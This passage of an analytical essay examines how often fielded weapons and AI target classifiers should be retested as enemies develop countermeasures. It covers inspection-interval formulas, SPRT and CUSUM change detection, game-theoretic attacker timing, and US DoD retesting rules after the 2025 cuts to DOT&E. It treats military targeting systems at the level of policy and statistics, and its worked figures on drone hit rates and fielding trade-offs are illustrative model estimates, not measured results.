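Engineers solved this problem long ago for equipment whose failures stay hidden until someone inspects it. *Inspection Policies*, a textbook chapter that covers standby generators and stored missiles, derives the same square root and notes that it matches a classic formula for how often a business should reorder stock. The only change needed here is that the hidden failure comes from a countermeasure instead of a broken part.

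For example, if a test costs $200,000 and a month of degraded performance costs $1 million, the best interval between tests is about 1.4 months when countermeasures take five months to arrive and 3.1 months when they take 24. A nearly fivefold difference in arrival time changes the interval by a factor of only 2.2. If an owner plans for 24 months but countermeasures take five, testing every 3.1 months costs him about $319,000 a month in tests and lost performance, compared with $270,000 at the better interval. Testing once a year would cost him $638,000 a month. A rough estimate of the arrival rate is therefore enough to rule out a bad schedule, though not to find the best one.

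The chapter's exact version of the formula also sets a limit on how much a test can cost and still be worthwhile. Finding a countermeasure and repairing the system against it gives the owner five more good months on average, worth $5 million in the example. If one test costs more than that, the owner does better never to retest. A large live-fire exercise might exceed that limit even if a laboratory test does not.

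The hardest number to supply is d, since a month with a failing missile may lead to the loss of aircraft, lives or a battle. An owner who can't put a price on that can instead limit how much degradation to accept. A procedure published by the US Federal Railroad Administration sets the time between inspections so that, at a chosen level of confidence, no more than a certain percentage of the units in service have failed. Under the model, keeping the average degraded share at 5% requires a test every 16 days if countermeasures take five months to arrive, or every two and a half months if they take 24 months. But the railway procedure assumes that units fail at random, so most of them work at any given time. A countermeasure affects a whole fleet at once, so a 5% share means that all its weapons are degraded at the same time, for an average of 18 days a year.

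### When repair is the slow part

The calculation so far treats repair as instant. With real repairs, each cycle has three stages. The weapon works for five months on average, then goes about half a month before the next monthly test finds the countermeasure, then waits for a fix. If the fix takes 12 months, the low end of the 2017 forecast for a complete F-35 mission data load, the share of time in working order is:

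5/(5 + 0.5 + 12) = 29%

If the fix takes half a month, the share is 5/(5 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 83%.

More frequent tests hardly help when repair is slow. If a repair takes 12 months, even instant detection would raise the 29% share by less than one percentage point. But moving from yearly to monthly tests raises the share from 37% to 83% when a repair takes half a month. An army that takes a year to field a fix should therefore spend any additional money on faster repairs rather than more tests.

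Testing is still useful when repair is slow, because once the owner knows about the problem, he can switch to another weapon, change tactics or keep crews out of danger until the fix arrives. Before he finds out, he is planning operations around a 95% success rate that is out of date.

The calculation may still overestimate the share, because it assumes every repaired weapon works well for another five months on average. In Ukraine, the second Russian response to the JDAM bomb took about two months. If repairs last only that long, the share with monthly tests and half-month repairs drops from 83% to 67%.

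### Why discounting old results does not work

A tester might keep the old results instead of retesting, and give them less weight as they age. Suppose he multiplies the weight of each trial by e^(−1), or 0.37, after five months. The 59 successes then count as about 22, and the formula for a test without failures gives a lower bound of about 87%, which looks suitably cautious compared with the original 95%.

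In the model, however, there is a 63% chance that a countermeasure has arrived by then and cut the success rate to 10%, so the expected success rate is 41%. Discounting reduced the amount of evidence, but the remaining evidence was still all successes, so the bound fell slowly. The bound would take 19 months to reach 10%, by which time a countermeasure would almost certainly have arrived.

Discounting older trials makes sense for gradual changes, such as dirt building up on a lens, because last month's trials are then nearly as informative as this month's. With a sudden countermeasure, old trials remain as informative as ever until it arrives and are almost worthless afterward, so giving every trial a weight of 0.37 is wrong both before and after.

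Two new trials can be enough to tell whether a countermeasure has arrived. At five months, the chance that none has arrived is 37%. A hit is 9.5 times as likely if the weapon still succeeds 95% of the time as it is if a countermeasure has cut its success rate to 10%. One hit against the enemy's current equipment therefore raises the chance that no countermeasure has arrived to 85%, and a second raises it to 98%. Two shots are too few to establish that the weapon is 95% reliable, as the original 59 did, but two hits show that those earlier results very likely still apply.

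### Using combat results as a test

A weapon in regular use produces new trials every day, so its owner may not have to wait for the next formal test to learn whether the last result still holds. The standard method for analysing such trials as they arrive is the sequential probability ratio test, which dates from the Second World War. According to *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020), a captain in the US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance wanted a rule for ending anti-aircraft gunnery trials early when the results were already clear. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the test in response, and officials found it useful enough to keep secret from the enemy for a time.

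After each hit or miss, Wald's test updates the odds that a weapon has degraded. Suppose a healthy weapon hits 90% of the time, a degraded one hits 50% of the time, and the owner accepts a 5% chance of error either way. A miss is five times as likely from the degraded weapon, so each miss multiplies the odds of degradation by five. A hit is 1.8 times as likely from the healthy one, so each hit divides the odds by 1.8. The odds start at one to one, and the test stops when they reach 19 to 1 in either direction. Two misses at the start bring the odds to 25 to 1, which is enough to declare the weapon degraded. Six hits at the start are enough to declare it healthy.

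Under Wald's approximation, the test takes an average of about five shots if the weapon is degraded and seven if it is healthy. Working through the possible sequences gives a higher average for the degraded weapon, six or seven shots, because the odds usually jump past 19 rather than reaching it exactly. A test with a fixed number of shots would need 13 for the same error rates.

Wald's test assumes that the weapon stays in the same condition throughout, but a countermeasure arrives partway through a campaign. By then, a long run of hits may have pushed the odds so far toward "healthy" that it would take many misses to bring them back. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes a method called CUSUM that avoids this problem by never letting the tally fall below its starting point. The owner raises an alarm when the tally reaches a set level.

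A higher alarm level means fewer false alarms but slower detection. Xie and colleagues give an approximate delay of |log α|/D, where α is the rate of false alarms and D is the average information each shot gives about whether the weapon has changed. For a fall from 90% to 50%, D is 0.51. If the owner accepts one false alarm in 1,000 healthy shots, the average delay is about 14 shots. Accepting one in 100 cuts it to nine. A fall from 90% to 10% is much easier to detect, so a tally designed for it needs only about four shots, even at the one-in-1,000 rate.

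So field monitoring could find a strong countermeasure within days if someone sees what each shot does, but with Excalibur in Ukraine, often no one did. If crews can confirm the result of only one shot in ten, detecting a change after 14 results takes 140 shots, and the results they do see may be unrepresentative. Wojton and colleagues mention two further problems from formal testing that would be worse in combat. The next trial may start before the last one has been scored, and the people involved may disagree about the result.

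A run of misses could also come from bad coordinates, a new crew or a week of fog, so an alarm should lead to a proper test before any software change. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* treats inspections and symptoms as complementary ways for an owner to discover a failure, with symptoms appearing some time after the failure occurs. For a drone that flies hundreds of attacks a month, symptoms appear quickly and a scheduled retest adds little. A missile in a peacetime depot shows no symptoms, so its owner can discover a failure only by retesting it.

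### An enemy who does not arrive at random

The most obvious objection to the model is that it uses calendar time. Enemies learn from encounters, and they learn little from a weapon in storage. The formulas still work if the owner counts combat shots instead of months. Suppose a countermeasure appears after an average of 500 combat shots. A force that fires 100 shots a month would have five months on average before it appears, while one that fires 1,000 a month would have two weeks. Retesting after every 140 shots would suit both forces better than retesting on a fixed date, assuming the costs of testing and of degraded shots stay in proportion. Counting shots misses what an enemy learns from spies, captured equipment or published videos.

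Counting countermeasures also lets the owner correct a bad first guess about how often they appear. *Optimal Replacement Policies for a Ballistic Missile* includes policies that adjust the interval between replacements as information about failures accumulates. The owner could do the same by treating his initial estimate of one countermeasure every five months as two seen in ten months. After 14 more months of combat without another, he would have two in 24 months, or one every 12. With the test costs used earlier, the best interval between tests would lengthen from 1.4 to 2.2 months. Months without combat should not change the estimate.

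A weapon's success is harder to account for, because countermeasures may arrive faster as the weapon does more damage. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* allows for a changing rate by letting the frequency of checks vary over time. In the version in *Inspection Policies*, the best frequency is proportional to the square root of the current failure rate, so if success makes countermeasures four times as likely, the owner should test twice as often. If the rate climbs steadily from zero, the mean arrival time is five months and test costs are the same as before, retests fall at roughly 2.4, 3.9, 5.1 and 6.1 months. The schedule starts again after each repair.

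In *Evaluating Synthetic Cyber Deception Strategies Under Uncertainty via Game Theory Approach*, Shahin, Maghanaki and Chen (2026) found something similar in a simulation of computer defence. When the attacker became more effective by learning, the best policy for reconfiguring the system depended on the attacker's learning rate and the cost of each change.

Even a rising rate of countermeasures assumes that they arrive at random, but a real enemy can choose when to introduce them. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) studies a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of a computer system. Either can spend resources to take it over at any time, but neither knows who controls it until he moves. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) proves for an extension of this game that if the defender has to fix his strategy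 in advance, evenly spaced resets are a best response to an attacker whose attack times are independently random. This supports regular retests against an enemy whose countermeasures arrive at random. But an enemy who has a countermeasure ready and knows the test dates can introduce it the day after a test. The weapon is then degraded for almost the entire interval instead of half of it on average, which is a reason to keep the dates secret or vary them.

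An opponent may also save a countermeasure for an important battle. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models this choice for an attacker who knows of a flaw in a target's computers. Using the flaw may reveal it, but if the attacker waits, the target may fix it anyway. In one example, the roll of a die sets each year's stakes from 1 to 6. The flaw is certain to last another year if unused, but has only a 50% chance if used. The attacker's best policy is to wait for a roll of at least 4. If the stakes instead double with each higher number on the die, from 1 to 32, the paper's formula implies that he should wait for a 5 or 6.

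An enemy who reasons this way will reveal a countermeasure when it does the most damage, so the loss will be greater than the average for a degraded month. Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, propose a rival model because some of the quantities that Axelrod and Iliev use are hard to measure. *When to Reset Your Keys* (2016) raises the same problem with FlipIt, which relies on detailed knowledge of the attacker, and suggests that defenders could learn from partial feedback instead. These models are more useful for showing what a retest schedule misses when it assumes that countermeasures arrive at random than for setting the retest dates.

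### Countermeasures that a retest cannot find

All the intervals above also assume that a retest finds any countermeasure the enemy has. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* covers tests that can miss one by chance. If a monthly test has a 50% chance of missing a countermeasure each time, repeated tests still eventually find it, but the average delay before discovery rises from half a month to a month and a half. If repairs take half a month, the share of time the system is in working order falls from 83% to 71%.

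Retesting does not help if the test contains only old threats. A vehicle classifier could pass every month against last year's camouflage while the enemy uses a new kind, and the repeated passes would make its owner more confident.

*Inspection Policies* deals with a similar problem in stored missiles, where ground tests cannot find some faults because they appear only under the stresses of flight. It treats the missile as two parts. Maintenance after each test makes one part as good as new, while the other keeps degrading until a complete overhaul.

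Countermeasures can be divided in the same way into those that resemble something in the test and those that don't, which stay hidden from it. Suppose one in ten is hidden. If, on average, a new countermeasure arrives every five months, a hidden one arrives every 50 months. After a year of monthly tests, there is a 21% chance that the enemy has a hidden countermeasure, whatever the tests found. If half of all countermeasures are hidden, the chance is 70%. Even with continuous testing and instant repair, if one in ten is hidden, the chance that the weapon faces no countermeasure falls below 80% after about 11 months.

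The missile's owner schedules an overhaul before hidden faults make it too unreliable, even if it has passed every test. The closest equivalent for a classifier is to rebuild the test itself on a schedule, using recent recordings from the front, captured equipment and disguises invented by people trying to defeat the model. The owner can't calculate the right interval from the test results, because they leave out the hidden share. Countermeasures that have already turned up in combat provide some evidence of its size. If the existing test would have missed three of the last ten, 30% is a reasonable first estimate, though it excludes anything the enemy is still holding back.

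## Retesting after fielding in current acquisition rules

An armed force does not automatically have to retest a weapon that has stopped working against the enemy. In the United States, the Pentagon writes the retesting rules for its own programmes, and under them a change in the weapon is more likely to trigger a new test than a change in the enemy. Britain and NATO have their own rules, which may differ.

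### What triggers a new test

The main American rule on weapons that can choose their own targets is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023). It requires enough testing before fielding to give confidence that a weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational tests of AI-enabled systems more broadly, including unarmed ones such as software that picks out vehicles in drone video. The table shows what can trigger a test or review after fielding.

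| Rule | Change in the system | Change in the enemy | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive, tests after changes | yes, for "any further changes to the system" | no | the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, directs the work |
| Directive, monitoring | yes, if it could make the weapon unsafe | perhaps, as a change in the "operational environment" | the service that owns the weapon, with two Pentagon offices |
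| Directive, senior review | yes, if the change is substantial | only if the weapon has also changed | three senior officials |
| Manual | yes, if the programme's criteria include it | yes, if the programme's criteria include it | the programme manager |

The directive's tests after fielding are mainly about safety. Testers check that a change has not damaged "critical safety features", and the monitoring covers anything that could make the weapon attack the wrong target or let outsiders interfere with it. Suppose an enemy covers its tanks with frames and netting, and a drone's hit rate falls from 80% to 30%. If the drone flies past the tanks without attacking anything else, the monitoring clause may not call for a retest. But the directive's definition of failure includes decoys and other countermeasures, and officials must confirm before fielding that someone will watch for changes in the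 weapon's surroundings and input data. Officials could use those clauses to order a retest, but they could also decide against one.

Under the senior review, an unmodified weapon keeps its approval whatever the enemy does. But if engineers change its software to recognise tanks under netting, and the new version differs enough from the approved one, it needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent, but the waiver does not cover the directive's separate testing requirements.

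Many drones don't need this review because the directive classes a drone as semi-autonomous if its pilot picks the target, as pilots do with NORDA's guidance module. The testing requirements still apply to these drones.

The Department of Defense manual gives more weight to the enemy. A programme's test strategy must list the measures that testers will re-evaluate because of the "rapidly changing threat environment", and test organisations must be able to detect drift in time. But the programme manager sets the criteria that trigger a test after fielding. These could require a retest within a month once a new kind of camouflage has been seen in two battles, or they could cover only software updates. Because the manager is accountable for cost and schedule, he has some reason to prefer criteria limited to software updates. DOT&E can object when it reviews the plans, but only for programmes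 on its oversight list.

The manual also excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The rules could therefore omit a jammer that learns its responses in flight, even though it changes more often than any system they cover.

The rules are less clear about who pays for retests. The manual commits the department to funding tests throughout a system's life and requires the programme manager to provide the infrastructure for testing and retraining. Neither document names a budget for unplanned retests, and an enemy's next countermeasure is hard to plan for. The F-35 programme office's cuts to flight tests of mission data show the risk of letting a programme control the money for its own tests.

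These triggers may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline is 3 September.

### What electronic warfare practice does differently

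A change in an enemy signal is enough to start reprogramming and a new test of a warning receiver, even if the aircraft and its software have not changed.

The AI rules don't set an equally definite trigger for retesting. The manual asks programme managers to consider whether they can build a supply of new data to keep models up to date, but it doesn't require anyone to collect examples of the enemy's latest disguises. Part of the difficulty is technical, because a classifier often can't flag an unfamiliar input the way a receiver can. An AI programme therefore needs some other trigger, such as a captured disguise or several confirmed misses against the same type of vehicle.

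The Air Force also has a standard for how quickly electronic warfare laboratories must reprogram systems, which the F-35 laboratory failed to meet in 2016. The directive requires testers to show that an autonomous weapon can be reprogrammed with "sufficient rapidity", but it gives no number of hours or days.

The AI manual requires testers to keep a set of test data that developers never see, so that developers can't tune a model to pass. That set is supposed to grow over time, so it could include new camouflage as it appears. The manual also requires test organisations to support ways of returning a fielded system to an earlier version when it misbehaves. This helps if an update contains a fault, but not if the enemy has a new countermeasure, because the earlier version is probably just as vulnerable.

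### What the National Academies recommended in 2023

The National Academies wanted the Air Force to keep testing AI systems through deployment and maintenance, with software monitoring each model while it runs. Because the monitor could fail too, they proposed that testers use a simulated attack to make a model fail and check that the monitor detects the failure. They also wanted testers to work closely with red teams, people who play the enemy and look for weaknesses, so that each weakness they find can become part of a test.

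The National Academies expected attacks on AI to evolve quickly at first, as cyberattacks did in the early 2000s, and more comprehensive defences to come later. If they are right, test results for current models will go out of date faster than results for later ones.

The committee's first recommendation on organisation was to put one general or senior civilian in charge of AI testing, with enough authority and money to change how the whole department works. It found that nobody below the Secretary of the Air Force and the service chiefs had that authority. The Air Force had taken similar advice about experimentation after a 2015 study, and the committee judged the result a great success. The committee also recommended a more flexible way of buying AI, and warned that treating AI requirements like hardware requirements would cause unnecessary delays. It therefore wanted both more testing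 and faster updates.

The Pentagon has since issued much more guidance. The December 2024 manual requires monitoring plans and calls for test plans to set out the regression tests that each retrained model needs, which is close to what the committee wanted. Two guidebooks followed on developmental testing, which engineers do while a system is still being developed. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) came out in February 2025, and its *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025), on autonomous systems, came out that September. The manual relies on programme managers and DOT&E rather than creating the senior post that the committee recommended. DOT&E lost most of its staff less than six months after the manual took effect.

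### The Pentagon's test office after the 2025 cuts

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 to get an independent view of how weapons perform in realistic conditions. According to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*, a weapon cannot enter full production without the office's approval. That gives DOT&E more leverage before fielding than after it.

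In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). He called some of its work redundant and expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. CBS News puts the office's budget at about $377 million. Sources put its previous civilian staff at 82, 118 or 126, though the last figure counts authorised posts rather than people. Hegseth also ended contractor support within seven days, which stopped the work of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a think tank that had supplied technical expertise.

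The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined the results in 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) summarizes the audit's findings and says the testing office had partly recovered to 45 positions by September 2025. But Hegseth's memo had already allowed for 30 civilians and 15 military staff, the same total, so the testing office may not have regained anyone.

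DOT&E's oversight list held between 237 and 266 programmes for several years, then fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later. Staff cuts can't explain the whole drop, because some programmes left the list after they finished testing or the Pentagon cancelled them. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast acquisition route. DOT&E staff told the auditors that they now oversaw weapons outside their fields, and pointed to gaps in electronic warfare expertise.

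The auditors identified a risk but did not confirm that the cuts had caused a faulty weapon to reach troops. The Army, Navy and Air Force have their own test teams, so operational testing continues. The cuts may matter more for retesting, because a programme manager can now more easily leave the enemy out of the criteria that trigger a retest without an independent expert objecting.

Retesting is also harder for outsiders to check. By August 2026 DOT&E had removed its reports, including old ones, from public view, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. The concern is reasonable, since a report on which signals a receiver misses could save an enemy months of work. But the law requires the office to publish the annual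 reports it sends to Congress, and two members of Congress wrote to Hegseth that public reports help get critical faults fixed. Such reports revealed that the F-35's reprogramming laboratory was falling behind.

### What the 2026 push for speed requires

The June memorandum aims to speed up adoption and includes a general duty to test. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls for fielded systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable". A law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement*, mentions tests of security and reliability.

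A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September deals more directly with repeated reviews but covers only weapons and sensors used against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless "a material change creates new risk". Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system, and officials must accept test results from other services that face the same threat. Hegseth had issued a corrected copy by 10 November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

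A safety review doesn't measure how well a jammer works against this month's drones, so the limit on repeating safety reviews need not prevent new performance tests. Sharing results could help, since a unit that discovers a new drone frequency could tell others about it. But other services might also rely on an old passing result after the enemy has adapted. The memo also allows time-limited approvals while paperwork is unfinished. Officials could use these to give test results an expiry date, if they based the length of each approval on how fast enemies adapt.

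On 30 September Hegseth ordered work on a new acquisition process for autonomous systems that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* also describes a Senate proposal for a robotics command with its own authority over operational tests. Such a command would hear about countermeasures sooner than a distant test office, but it would also judge equipment it wanted to use.

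AI tools may soon make fixes faster to write. Rules that took effect in September 2026 still require AI-generated code to go through the same or similar review and security testing as human-written code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Testing could then be an even larger share of repair time than it is for the F-35.

### When an untested fix is worth the risk

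The argument for speed is that while testers examine a fix, soldiers keep using a weapon the enemy can defeat. Hegseth summed it up in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The opposing argument is that a fix may break something else. F-35 updates, for example, have repeatedly broken functions that worked in earlier versions. Each argument is right in some cases, and a rough calculation can help show which applies.

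Suppose drone units make 1,000 attacks a week and need a week to collect the results. The current software still hits 60% of the time. A new version should hit 80%, but a fault could reduce that to 20%. Giving every unit the new version at once gains 200 hits in the first week if it works and loses 400 if it doesn't, so it raises the expected number of hits only if the chance of a fault is below one in three. If a countermeasure has already cut the current version's hit rate to 10%, even the faulty version would do better, so waiting for results would only lose hits.

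This calculation counts only hits and misses. If the fault makes drones attack friendly vehicles or civilian trucks, a few such attacks could outweigh hundreds of extra hits. This is a good reason to always test the safety functions first, as the Department of Defense directive requires, but to be more flexible about how much proof of effectiveness to demand before release.

One compromise is to run a short regression test before release and monitor the weapon closely afterwards. For a vision model, much of the test can use stored images, which a computer can rerun overnight. If the model mistook none of about 3,000 images of friendly vehicles for targets, the formula for trials without a failure would support a claim that it avoids this mistake "at least 99.9%" of the time. The images would have to be independent, so 3,000 frames from one video would not be enough. Testers would add a smaller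 set of images showing the new countermeasure, since the old ones can't reveal whether the fix works.

Commanders could then give the new version to a tenth of the drones. In the first example, a fault would reduce the first week's hits by 40 instead of 400, although a good version would add only 20 instead of 200. Units would have to record which version made each attack and keep the old one ready to reload. The manual already provides for automatic alerts and for returning to earlier versions, but neither the manual nor the directive includes results from a programme that has worked this way.
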